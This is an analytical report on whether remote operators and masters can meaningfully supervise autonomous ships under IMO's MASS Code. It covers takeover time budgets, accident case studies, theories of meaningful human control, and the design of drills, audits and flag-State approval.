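| National rule | Ship Safety Act and exemptions by function | Norwegian equivalence approval; Australian certificates | One-year permit in Flanders; exemptions from Rhine rules | Workboat Code Edition 3 | Undecided; ABS will compare the concept with the MASS Code |

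The table leaves out Japan's MEGURI2040 programme and China's container ship *Zhi Fei*, but this is not a judgement on how well their operators have documented them. A photo caption in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) credits *Zhi Fei* with the first fully autonomous end-to-end container voyage. Software can steer a whole voyage while a master and crew watch from the bridge, so the caption alone does not show who was in command or whether anyone had left the ship.

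The largest gap concerns navigators who supervise several ships. Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, comes closest to claiming that its navigators do this. Haagensen (2026), one of its executives, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that several of the company's uncrewed vessels can work at the same time in the Middle East under one shore centre, where operators monitor them and intervene when required. However, "multiple vessels" under one centre could still mean one operator for each vessel. The Norwegian ratio of three to one applies only to engineers.

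It is also unclear who is ashore for each of the pilot projects on the Rhine, how many vessels a Reach Remote master may command, and what the software on the *Yara Birkeland* may decide about other traffic. The companies and regulators could answer most of these questions by publishing the manning documents and the conditions of each permit.

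## Can a supervising human take over in time?

On most of the larger vessels now in service, somebody on board can still walk to the bridge if the software fails. When vessels sail without a crew, the remote operator may be the only person who can take over, sometimes with less than two minutes to do it. An operator watching one ship in open water probably has enough time, but one who is busy with another ship may not. A master who has to come from elsewhere will often arrive too late for a close encounter.

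Under IMO's Code, the people running the ship should be prepared to take over from the software at any time and able to do so "without risk to the outcome of the task". They should also have ample time and information, although the Code gives no figure for "ample". The standard in its chapter on software is only that people can take over in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption.

Both expectations can be met only if the software warns the operator early. If it hands over control with fifteen seconds left, even a well-prepared operator does not have ample time.

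### Why watching is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial process control. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest. They also ask the operator to monitor the automation, but Bainbridge, citing earlier research on vigilance, wrote that people can keep an effective watch for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Meanwhile the operator's manual skills fade from lack of use, and good automation makes this worse because the operator intervenes less often.

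Suppose Costa is supervising an uncrewed container ship at three in the morning, and nothing has happened for four hours. She can still see the radar picture, but she has stopped working out what each echo will do next. When an alert sounds, she has to find out where the ship is, which vessels matter, what the software was about to do and why the alert sounded. Researchers call this being "out of the loop".

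The operator may also be wrong about which control mode the ship is in. The software might be steering while a colleague controls the speed, and this arrangement might have changed when the ship left the harbour. If she is wrong, she may give a command that has no effect or wait for a turn the software won't make.

Supervisors can also fail to take over because they have gradually come to trust the equipment. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite navigation antenna had come loose soon after it left Bermuda, and the receiver had begun estimating the position from speed and heading. Small letters on the display showed the change, but successive watches relied on this estimate for more than 30 hours. The equipment had worked well for years, so the officers had little reason to doubt it.

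Many alarms can also sound at once. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators faced more than 100 alarms within minutes. A ship that loses a generator could have the same problem on a smaller scale, because each system the generator supplied may raise its own alarm.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies, finds that unsafe actions by operators cluster in handovers and emergencies. This is partly to be expected, since a supervising operator does little at other times. A record of uneventful voyages is therefore poor evidence that operators can take over.

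An alert also depends on the software detecting its own difficulty. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) distinguish failures that the software detects from those it does not. The operator has to notice the undetected failures unprompted, which is difficult during a long, quiet watch. Under the Code, each automated system should be able to detect whether it is still within its design limits, but a camera system that mistakes a kayak for a wave would not detect a problem.

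### The loss of HMNZS *Manawanui*

On 5 October 2024 the Royal New Zealand Navy's survey ship HMNZS *Manawanui* was working near a reef off the Samoan island of Upolu. The crew tried to change course, but the ship kept heading for land. They concluded that the thrusters had stopped responding, but the navy's court of inquiry later established that the autopilot was still on. The ship ran onto the reef, caught fire and sank the next day. All 75 people on board survived.

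The court attributed the grounding to a series of human errors that left the autopilot engaged. A panel on the bridge showed whether the autopilot was on. The standard response to a suspected thruster failure should have led the crew to check it, but apparently nobody did. The court also criticized training, planning, supervision and risk assessment, so confusion about the autopilot only partly explains the grounding.

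*Manawanui* was a conventional ship with people on the bridge and no satellite link between them and the controls. They had noticed the danger and decided to act, but they were wrong about who or what was steering, and that mistake used up the time they had left.

When a command has no effect, a remote operator has more possible causes to consider than an operator on board. The link may have failed, another station may have control, the software may have rejected the command, or the steering gear may be broken. Each requires a different response, so the screen has to show which one has occurred.

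### What researchers have measured

Evidence on takeovers at sea comes mainly from small studies. One of the most useful is an experiment by Veitch and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), whose Shore Control Lab is an experimental remote operations centre. The 32 participants, who were gamers and navigators, had either 20 or 60 seconds to act.

Cheng and colleagues appear to have analysed the same experiment in more detail. The vessel was a virtual copy of *milliAmpere2*, a small passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim, and the task was to avoid a collision. The researchers built a statistical model of how the conditions affected two kinds of error, failing to take over in time and steering badly afterwards.

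Available time had the greatest effect on takeover performance, followed by task complexity and whether the participant was warned beforehand. Boredom had a significant effect only in combination with available time. Experience made no significant difference. Based on these results, a Company would gain more from software that gives an earlier warning than from choosing navigators over gamers.

The experiment compared two fixed time limits, so it cannot show how long people need. A small ferry also responds much faster than a loaded container ship. The small sample could have hidden a real advantage of experience. It also makes the finding about boredom less secure than the others, because that finding depends on a combination of two conditions.

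The best figure for takeover time comes from inland shipping. Christensen and colleagues cite first experiments by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers will need more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Because this is a lower bound for easy cases, it should not be treated as a target for hard ones.

Taking over takes much longer if the person is not already at the controls. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 qualified masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer (*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, 2025). For a master, a ship run by a junior officer is a little like an autonomous one, since it operates without the master until something goes wrong.

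The masters estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation. Some estimated as many as ten minutes. For their most stressful call, they recalled taking 3.1 minutes when 8.1 were available. The estimates barely correlated with experience, so a Company should not assume that a veteran will be quicker.

These figures come from memory, and Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that 47 people can hardly represent the world's masters. The figures also include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already seated at a control station doesn't need to make. The times are more relevant to a master elsewhere in the building, or to an officer who has left the bridge of a ship like the Polaris ore carrier.

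Car drivers appear to take over much faster than remote ship operators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across studies, with individual study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they have been occupied with a demanding task. The car average should not be used for ships, because a driver can look up and see the road, while a remote operator has to combine radar, cameras and a chart. The operator may also have to understand a developing encounter between three ships, which takes much longer than putting a hand on the wheel.

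### A time budget

The time available for a takeover is the distance between the point of detection and the last safe point for action, divided by the closing speed. Suppose an autonomous ship and another vessel are closing at 24 knots. If the software detects the other vessel at three nautical miles and somebody must act by one mile, the supervisor has five minutes to take over.

Now suppose a small craft appears at one mile, closing at 18 knots, and somebody must act before it is half a mile away. That person has 100 seconds. In both cases, the remaining distance is for the ship to respond.

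The satellite link takes up little of this time. A signal travels roughly 72,000 kilometres from ship to shore through a geostationary satellite, which takes about a quarter of a second, and the operator's command takes the same time to return. Processing the video adds further delay. The table is based on an assumed total of two seconds for these steps, which is generous, and a further ten seconds for the software to confirm the target and raise an alert.

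For orientation, decision and takeover, the first column uses the 20-second lower bound from the inland experiments. The last column uses the masters' 3.1 minutes (186 seconds). The 60 seconds for a busy operator is an assumption.

| Step | Operator watching this ship | Operator busy with another ship | Master called from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link delay, both ways | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Confirming the target and raising the alert | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
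| Orientation, decision and takeover | 20 s | 60 s | 186 s |
| Total | 32 s | 72 s | 198 s |
| Margin with the ship (300 s) | 268 s | 228 s | 102 s |
| Margin with the small craft (100 s) | 68 s | 28 s | 98 s too late |

The encounter between two ships looks manageable on average in every column, but nine of the 47 masters put their emergency response at five minutes. That would take up all the available time, even before adding time for the link and the alert.

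With the small craft, the operator has 88 seconds to do everything that follows the alert. An operator who is already watching the ship may manage that. One who is in the middle of a radio call about another ship has little room for error, and calling the master for a decision is pointless.

The result also depends heavily on when the software detects the craft. Detection at three-quarters of a mile would leave 50 seconds, less than the busy operator needs. Detection at two miles would leave five minutes. Better sensors can therefore buy far more time than a faster satellite link, at least when software is steering and a person only supervises. (For a person steering directly in a narrow channel, even a short delay can make the ship hard to control.)

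Software can also use up the time that early detection gains. If it spends 40 seconds trying to resolve the encounter before it alerts the operator, the operator has 60 seconds left instead of 100. Alerting the operator immediately avoids this delay, but it produces many alerts about encounters the software would have handled, and operators may learn to ignore alerts. Designers have to choose how long the software tries before it alerts the operator, and test that choice with real operators.

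A calculation like this belongs in the ship's risk assessment. Neurohr and colleagues explain that the risk tool developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency includes operator response time and workload in its assessment of how well an ROC works as a safeguard. If operators cannot respond within the time available, the Company should not count human takeover as a safeguard for that hazard. The software would have to handle the hazard alone, or the operational envelope would have to exclude it.

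### Displays, alerts and explanations

Under the Code, remote operators should know which location has control, which systems they can control, and the state of the connection. Software should also provide timely indicators of what each task is doing. The evidence for this comes more from accidents than from experiments. On both *Manawanui* and *Royal Majesty*, an indicator showed the true mode, but the crew overlooked it.

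The mode needs to appear where the operator is already looking, and a change of mode should attract attention. NTNU researchers have built a control-room prototype with a large camera view and explicit cues for mode and authority. Christensen and colleagues adapted it for their own trials but did not compare it with an ordinary display, so their results do not show how many seconds it saves.

IMO's provisions on alerts address the problem of too many alarms more directly. Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert, and that alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action. An audible alert should direct the operator to the right task station. The system should also alert the operator when a critical system is about to exceed its design limits, not only after it has.

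The survey of masters gives some reason to think current alarms fall short. Of 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 said the officer's handover was effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms, and 11 found the alarms ineffective. An officer can explain what has already been tried and what seems odd, which an alarm usually cannot. Wróbel and colleagues point out that a person who takes over from automation does not get this briefing, at least initially. An ROC could restore part of it by having a second operator follow the traffic and brief the colleague who takes over.

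Software that combines twenty alarms into one alert has to identify their common cause, and if it chooses the wrong one, the alert will mislead the operator, so the full list should remain one click away.

An explanation can do more than an alert if it arrives before the manoeuvre. The software might show its intended track on the chart, the collision rule it is applying and the alternative it rejected. Costa can then check the plan while there is still time to object. The review recommends displays of this kind. The best experimental support is indirect, since participants at NTNU performed worse without a decision aid, but that does not show which kind of explanation works best.

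Explanations also take time to read, and an operator with 100 seconds available can use a line on the chart but not a paragraph. The review therefore proposes systems that estimate the operator's workload and adjust how much they explain, though this adds more software that can be wrong. A persuasive explanation of a bad manoeuvre could also make the operator less likely to intervene.

None of this helps if the operator has fallen asleep. Conventional ships carry a watch alarm that the officer must reset every few minutes. If nobody resets it, the alarm sounds on the bridge and then alerts another officer. The Code states that watchkeeping duties should "maintain operational attentiveness" but does not specify how. A similar alarm in an ROC would be cheap, but it would only show that somebody is awake. Periodically asking the operator to predict what the nearest vessel will do would test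 awareness better.

### An override that works

An override that is independent of the navigation software matters most when that software has failed, because a frozen program can block any command that has to pass through it. On an uncrewed ship, even an independent override still depends on the link to carry the operator's command. An earlier draft, which Christensen and colleagues quote, called for navigation automation "capable of being overridden at all times". The adopted wording, which covers only locations that can control navigation, is more realistic.

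Another possible feature is a steering control that automatically disengages the autopilot when moved. With one on *Manawanui*, the crew's mistake about the mode might not have mattered. Christensen and colleagues used something similar on the water, with a joystick that overrode the software as soon as the operator moved it.

Taking over from an automated system can be made too easy. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were investigating a faulty indicator light when somebody apparently nudged the control column and switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody noticed the slow descent, and the aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing about 100 people. An override on a ship should take effect at once, but it should also trigger a clear alert so that nobody takes control by accident.

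### A fallback that buys time

The most promising remedy is to make the ship able to keep itself safe until the operator can catch up. For inland vessels, a MARIN study concludes that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. The main reason is the risk of a total loss of connection, when an operator ashore cannot take over at all.

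Christensen and colleagues have tested one way to control a vessel between an alert and a human takeover. Their software, *Semantic Lookout*, uses an AI model that interprets images. Other software first uses a camera picture to work out several short tracks that stay on the water. The model then chooses one cautious track or makes the vessel hold position. It cannot change the voyage plan, and the operator can override it at any time.

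The system is meant to handle hazards whose meaning matters, such as a diver's flag or a burning boat, which ordinary collision-avoidance software may treat as just another obstacle. On 40 harbour scenes, its choices matched people's judgements better than simple geometric rules did. In scenes with a fire, it increased the distance from the danger. Models that responded in under ten seconds retained most of the slower models' ability to interpret the scenes. The researchers also ran the whole sequence on the water, from alert to manoeuvre to operator takeover.

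Ten seconds is a tenth of the time available for a takeover on small craft, but the operator can use that time to start looking at the traffic. The evidence is still preliminary because it covers only forty scenes, the system relies on cameras alone, and a harbour test with one vessel is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a container ship at night in heavy rain.

Slowing down alone can help. Suppose the small craft is approaching at 6 knots and the ship is making 12. If the ship starts to slow at the moment of detection, so that the closing speed averages 12 knots instead of 18, they close the half mile in 150 seconds instead of 100. The busy operator's margin rises from 28 seconds to 78.

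A small ferry could easily slow down to give the operator more time, but a loaded bulk carrier loses speed so gradually that slowing would gain very little time over half a mile. Stopping may also be wrong if another ship is close astern. On a large ship, the software would have to start slowing much earlier or turn without waiting for the operator, and the flag State should know which it is approving.

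## What makes oversight substantive rather than nominal?

Oversight is substantive when the responsible person named by the Company has the information, time, authority and means to change the outcome. A master who takes over 98 seconds too late to avoid a small craft cannot change the outcome, so the oversight is nominal even though the ship has the human master the Code calls for.

### Meaningful human control

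The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but not on what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed a definition that engineers could design for. It argues that a person "in the loop" may have no real control, for instance if their job is to press a button whenever a light goes on. It says control requires both tracking and tracing.

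Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. It must do so reliably, even if the facts were different. Image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies lacked this reliability. It did well on its photographs only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

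A ship could have the same fault. Suppose its software keeps half a mile away from every strong radar echo, and on a hundred voyages it safely passes ferries, buoys and fishing boats. The Company wants it to keep clear because people might get hurt, but the software responds only to the echo. It might not avoid a kayak, which has a person in it but reflects very little radar. To test tracking, the Company has to vary the circumstances, for example by towing an empty kayak across the ship's path.

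A system can also follow an instruction exactly without serving the reason for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, and the more distant reasons behind them. Suppose Bakker sets the software to reach the pilot station by six, and it keeps to schedule while the sea rises and the containers work loose. The software has tracked his intention to arrive by six, but not his wish to deliver the cargo without endangering anyone.

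Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her to account. A Company can easily fail this test. For example, its engineer may know that the cameras sometimes mistake a kayak for a wave but not what that means in a busy bay, while its master knows the bay but not this flaw in the cameras.

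Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier decision, as when a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. Costa would bear some responsibility for what follows after accepting command without reading the list of defects. If the designers left a known defect off the list, that responsibility traces back to them.

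The theory is more useful for judging a whole arrangement than a particular watch. A system can meet both conditions without responding to its operator, as long as it responds to the relevant reasons of someone else in the chain, such as a designer or legislator. This works for a ship that has lost its link and entered a well-designed fallback state. But it also means a ship can be under meaningful human control even when its master can do nothing.

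Meaningful human control is still difficult to measure. *Meaningful human control* (2021) treats tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements and looks for the more general properties a system would need to meet them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated cars, combines measures of drivers' behaviour with questionnaires about their experience. A remote operations centre needs both kinds of evidence, since an operator may feel in control and still react too late.

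### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Blaming the person protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is Three Mile Island. Workers had accidentally left a valve closed, and nothing in the control room showed its position. The operators also had to infer the amount of cooling water from a misleading reading, and they shut off pumps that the automatic system had rightly started. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still concluded that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor.

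Elish also shows how certification can help create a crumple zone. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after its pilots had to take over from the autopilot and lost control. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. No certificate covers how well the two work together, so when the combination fails, the pilot is the only one left to blame. A ship's navigation software could pass a similar test by always alerting the operator twenty seconds before the last safe moment to act. Only a test of the software and the operator together would show whether that is enough time.

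Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients in pain. The accidents also became public only after months of inquiry, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

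The loss of *Manawanui* is a harder case because its crew, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, had an indicator that would have corrected their decisive mistake. Treating every blamed operator as a crumple zone would excuse people who had what they needed and did not use it. Elish is also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Her concept is a useful warning, but it does not establish how much control a particular person had.

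### Can requiring a human make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares 41 policies on government algorithms, in areas such as bail, policing and welfare, with research on how people use such tools. Most of the research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. London police officers, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges did overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release.

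In Green's view, a rule that requires a human then reassures the public that a faulty system is safe and shifts the blame from the managers who chose the system to the employee who used it. The same could happen at sea. A flag State with doubts about a navigation system might approve it because a remote operator will be watching. If the operator cannot catch the system's errors, the approval has no basis, and the operator could become the crumple zone.

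There are two good replies to Green. First, much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, where the decision-maker may never find out which judgement was right. A remote operator who turns the wrong way can usually see the result on the radar within minutes, so operators can learn from their mistakes and the Company can measure them. The experiments on takeovers at sea still give reason for caution. Second, operators do more than check the software's decisions. They also answer the coastguard and send for tugs, and a ship with nobody in that post would do these things worse.

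Green defines human oversight narrowly, as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. Much of the supervision of a ship happens earlier, when people set its operational envelope and test its fallback states.

Green does not want to abandon human oversight, and he considers how far it can improve an open empirical question. He proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public then review and approve the justification. Under the MASS Code, the evidence goes to the flag State, not the public. But requiring a written justification with evidence suits ships well, since the Company would have to show that its operators can catch the software's errors before it could count those operators as a safeguard.

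### Five tests of oversight

The "capability gap" that da Luz describes is the most practical of these ideas because a Company can check each post for missing information, time, authority or means before anything goes wrong. He adds that someone should be able to reconstruct afterwards what the responsible person did and whether intervention was realistically possible, which makes five tests in all.

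| Test | Question | Checks inside the Company |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the person tell when the software is wrong? | Review of accepted and rejected proposals |
| Time | Can the person understand the situation and act before the last safe moment? | Unannounced takeover drills, workload records |
| Authority | Will the person's decision stand, and will he or she escape punishment for it? | Protected reporting, the designated person's access to top management |
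| Means | Does the ship do what the person commands? | Override tests |
| Record | Can somebody else work out what happened? | Reconstruction exercises, near-miss reports |

The Code calls for internal processes that verify whether the Company's procedures are effective, but it does not list these checks. Liam Talbot, who co-chairs the autonomous ships group at IMarEST, the marine engineers' institute, describes the wider problem in *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*. The Code sets goals, so much work remains before an engineer can demonstrate that a particular system meets them. He wants the industry to link each requirement to the evidence that it has been met, and to the people who provide and accept that evidence.

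### Information

When navigation software proposes manoeuvres for an operator to accept or reject, the acceptance rate is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of oversight. A 98% acceptance rate could mean that the software is good or that the operator accepts proposals without checking them. Under some official guidance on algorithms, a decision counts as automated if people agree with the system too often. Green objects that people often make decisions worse by overruling algorithms, and that software which needs frequent correction should be improved or withdrawn.

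Counting the unsafe proposals an operator catches is more useful than measuring how often the operator is right. Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals in a month, and experienced masters later judge 20 of them unsafe. An operator who accepts all 1,000 is right 98% of the time but catches no errors. A colleague who rejects 50, including 15 of the unsafe ones, is right only 96% of the time but catches three-quarters of the unsafe proposals.

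The reviewers should not know what the operator decided or how the encounter ended, because a lucky outcome makes a bad decision look sensible. If real errors are too rare to judge anyone by, the Company can plant some in a simulator.

### Time, and how many drills are enough

In an unannounced takeover drill, the software hands over control or fails silently when the operator does not expect it. An observer measures how long the operator takes to describe the situation correctly and choose a safe action. A false target on a live display could make the operator steer a real ship into danger. The Company should therefore call the operator to a simulator without warning, or run the drill on a live ship in open water with a second operator ready to step in.

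Da Luz lists several situations that governments should test before they make the Code mandatory, including a weak connection, competing alerts from several ships, a change of command between centres and a software update that alters who does what. These situations would also make good drills. Workload records can help to choose when to hold them, such as around six in the morning if three ships tend to call at once then.

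The Code provides for drills between onboard crew and remote operators on emergencies and system failures, but it does not specify how many. If operators fail in a share *p* of takeovers, the chance that they succeed *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A centre with a 5% failure rate would therefore pass 59 drills in a row only 4.85% of the time (0.95⁵⁹), so 59 drills without a failure support a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1%, the Company needs 299 drills without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 4.95%.

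At one drill a month, 59 drills take almost five years and 299 take about 25. After twelve successes in the first year, the Company can claim only that the failure rate is below about 22%. A centre with a true failure rate of 5% has a 54% chance of passing all twelve drills.

The Company can still reach the target after one failure, but the number of drills required rises to 93 for the 5% level and 473 for the 1% level. It has to fix the number beforehand, because the calculation no longer holds if it continues until the figures look good.

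Even a 1% rate of failed takeovers is significant. If six ships each need 20 takeovers a year, operators would fail about once a year at that rate and six times a year at 5%. When an operator fails to take over, a fallback state may prevent an accident.

The arithmetic also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real events. Fifty-nine repetitions of one scenario, with the same operator in the same quiet week, provide little more evidence than a single drill. Combining all operators' results can hide a weak one. If nine operators never fail and a tenth fails half the time, the centre's average failure rate is 5%, but the ships are in much greater danger whenever the tenth is on watch.

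Realism is the harder assumption to satisfy. An operator who has just started a shift and suspects a drill is more alert than one who has watched an empty sea for four hours. A simulator makes it affordable to run hundreds of drills, but under the approval guidance in IMO's Code, simulation should not replace full-scale testing. A sensible Company would run most drills in the simulator and enough at sea to check whether the times are similar.

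### Authority

Pressure on a master often leaves no written trace, so authority is the hardest of the five to test. One check is to list every occasion when a master slowed down, diverted or stopped against a manager's wishes, and what happened to that master afterwards. If masters who do this get fewer shifts, the overriding authority in the safety management system has little practical effect.

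A protected reporting channel can reveal cases that never reached such a list. The Company promises not to punish honest reports, and somebody outside the reporter's chain of management receives them. American aviation has had such a channel since 1976. The space agency NASA runs it so that pilots need not report to their own regulator. Anonymity is harder to protect in a remote operations centre with only four masters, because a manager can easily guess who wrote a report. An outside body such as CHIRP may be safer there.

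The designated person's access to top management is also easy to check. The Company can record each problem that the designated person raised, how long the reply took and what changed. Requests that cost money, such as one for another night operator, give the best evidence of that access.

If a separate company runs the ROC, the designated person on the shipowning side may have no access to the managers who set the operators' rosters. Under the Code, certification of the ROC company should follow an approach similar to the ISM Code's, which suggests that the company should have its own designated person. The two designated persons should compare reports.

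### Means

An override test should begin with a failure, since that is when people will need the override. The Company can freeze the navigation software, switch to the backup link and have the operator on watch take control. The test should measure the time from the operator's command to the moment the ship begins to turn, because a confirmation on the screen shows only that the message arrived.

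The Company should repeat the test from every location that can control navigation, with the ship both loaded and empty, and after each relevant software update. It should also test other means of intervention, such as dropping the anchor remotely, because a master ashore who can steer but cannot drop the anchor cannot stop a drifting ship.

### The record and its limits

The IMO Code's rules on logging are fairly strong. Under them, systems should store data electronically for a set period of at least 30 days. The data should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operation and automated decisions where they apply. There should be means to protect onboard data during an incident and retrieve them afterwards, and the ROC should have tamper-proof storage. The flag State and marine investigation authorities should receive the data on request.

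Keeping data for thirty days is enough for an obvious accident but too short for problems that emerge slowly. If a near miss is reported after five weeks, the data may be gone, and an operator's growing habit of accepting every proposal may take months to show. The Company can keep the data longer, and should at least copy the relevant part as soon as anyone reports a near miss.

The Code also leaves open what counts as "appropriate detail". Reconstructing an automated decision requires the sensor data, the software version, its settings and what the screen displayed. Camera footage takes up a lot of storage, so a Company may be tempted to keep only the list of objects the software recognized. The record would then omit a kayak that the software missed. Even with complete data, it may be hard to explain why a system that learned from examples chose one track over another.

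The Code's logging rules also do not expressly give the data to the master or the remote operator. They may need it to show that they had no time to act, especially if others are already blaming them. (How investigators use the logs is a matter for after an accident.)

A reconstruction exercise tests whether the records are good enough to show what happened on a watch. Someone who was not on watch picks an hour from three weeks ago and tries to establish who had control, what the software proposed, what the operator could see and what the operator did. If they can't do this for a quiet night, the records probably won't be good enough to reconstruct a collision either.

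Near-miss reports can show what the operator believed at the time, which logs cannot. An operator may write, for example, that he mistook one ship for another or thought a colleague had control. Da Luz expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than routine voyages, because they show the point at which authority stops being usable. The number of reports is hard to interpret, since a fall may mean that ships are safer or that staff are afraid to report. To help interpret it, the Company can compare the reports with the logs. If the logs contain 40 unusually close passes and staff reported only three, the reporting system is not working.

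### How a check becomes a formality

A Company can carry out all of these checks and learn nothing from them. For each check, the table gives a likely way it could become a formality and a sign that this has happened.

| Check | How it becomes a formality | A sign of this |
|---|---|---|
| Review of proposals | Reviewers approve whatever ended well | Reviewers and operators never disagree |
| Unannounced drills | They always come on a weekday morning with the same scenario | Operators are much faster in drills than in real takeovers |
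| Workload records | The Company records monthly averages | No overlaps appear on nights when radio calls went unanswered |
| Protected reporting | Reports reach the manager they concern | Staff complain only after they have resigned |
| Designated person's access | It consists of one annual meeting | No request that costs money has ever succeeded |
| Override tests | A technician presses the button at the quay with everything working | No test has involved frozen software or the backup link |
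| Reconstruction exercises | Staff confirm that the files exist | Nobody has opened the sensor data |
| Near-miss reports | Managers reward a low number, or set a quota that staff fill with trivia | Serious events appear only in the logs |

Incentives explain most of these failures. The managers who run the checks usually also have to pay to fix the problems they find, for example by hiring another operator or keeping the vessel in port for a week. External auditors can help, but they visit only occasionally.

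The Company can also decide in advance how it will respond to a failure. For example, after a failed takeover drill, each operator at the centre might watch one fewer ship until the Company has found the cause and the operators have passed a new round of drills. Managers will find it easier to agree to such a rule before the first failure than afterwards, when they know which ships would have to stop.

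## Who approves and inspects the arrangement, and how independent are they?

The flag State administration approves an autonomous ship and every centre that operates it. It may delegate surveys and certification to a recognized organization, which the Company usually pays. The administration and the organization both rely on the applicant for most of their information about the software. Unlike the Company's managers, outside reviewers do not have to budget for an extra operator, but they can have other reasons to be lenient.

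### Five steps to approval

The applicant, whom the Code calls the Submitter, has to show that the ship will offer the safety, security and environmental protection expected of a conventional ship. IMO divides the process into five steps:

1. Preliminary design development. The applicant submits the concept of operations, outline drawings, a high-level risk assessment and a draft "approval basis", which sets out the requirements the ship has to meet.
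2. Preliminary design approval. The applicant assesses the risks of every function affected by automation or remote operation, lists each departure from the ordinary rules and writes a plan for testing the ship.
3. Testing. Simulations and tests of individual systems normally come before a full-scale test. The plan should cover faults, fallback states and unexpected inputs.
4. Final approval. The applicant summarizes why the design is as safe as a conventional one and declares that it meets the approval basis.
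5. Operation. The ship sails under any conditions attached to the approval, and later changes can reopen earlier steps.

The steps may overlap, and the flag State may accept a different process altogether.

A ship may start work during the third step under a provisional certificate, which the flag State limits to a stated period and area. Its individual systems should already have passed their tests, and it should have extra safeguards, such as operating differently from the final design. For example, a ship designed to sail without a crew might carry a full one.

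The applicant has a lot of influence over its own assessment. Under the Code it identifies the stakeholders, drafts the test plan, justifies the format of the risk assessment and proposes what surveyors should inspect later. The applicant knows the system best, and the flag State can reject any of this. But an official who does not understand image recognition may approve a test plan in which every small boat shows up well on radar. IMO mentions third-party verification but does not require it. A flag State could get some of the benefit cheaply by withholding a few test scenarios from the applicant until the tests.

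### Certificates, surveys and changes

Each ship should carry a MASS Safety Certificate, in addition to the certificate the ROC has for that ship. Surveys follow the SOLAS timetable, under which certificates last up to five years. The initial survey is followed by one each year, with a more thorough intermediate survey in the second or third year, and then by a renewal survey.

The initial survey should fully test the ship's functions and its connection to each ROC. IMO leaves the content of the annual surveys largely to the surveyor. Annual surveys of the ship should include, where appropriate, the operating records of its automated systems. The matching provision for the ROC does not mention records, although the ROC's records are the most likely to show late takeovers and unanswered calls. Flag States should ask for both sets of records.

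Several events can reopen an approval between surveys.

| Change | What should follow | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Additional survey, if the update counts as major | Somebody has to decide what is major |
| New concept of operations | New risk assessment for the changed parts, and a survey | The software can behave differently while the document stays the same |
| New ROC for a ship | ROC certificate and an additional survey of the ship | Slow if the old centre has failed |
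| Second ship at a ROC approved for one | ROC certificate for the second ship, and possibly a review of the first approval | The review is optional |
| Transfer to another flag | Old certificates lapse, and the new flag State has to be fully satisfied | The Company may choose a more lenient State |

Software is the hardest case because a ship may receive an update every month. Suppose a supplier retrains the image software, which then recognizes kayaks better but buoys worse. The concept of operations does not change, so it is unclear whether anyone has to repeat the risk assessment. The Company and the flag State should agree beforehand which updates need a survey, which need a test and which need only a notice. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a maker's plan for future software changes along with a medical device, and changes within the plan then need no new application.

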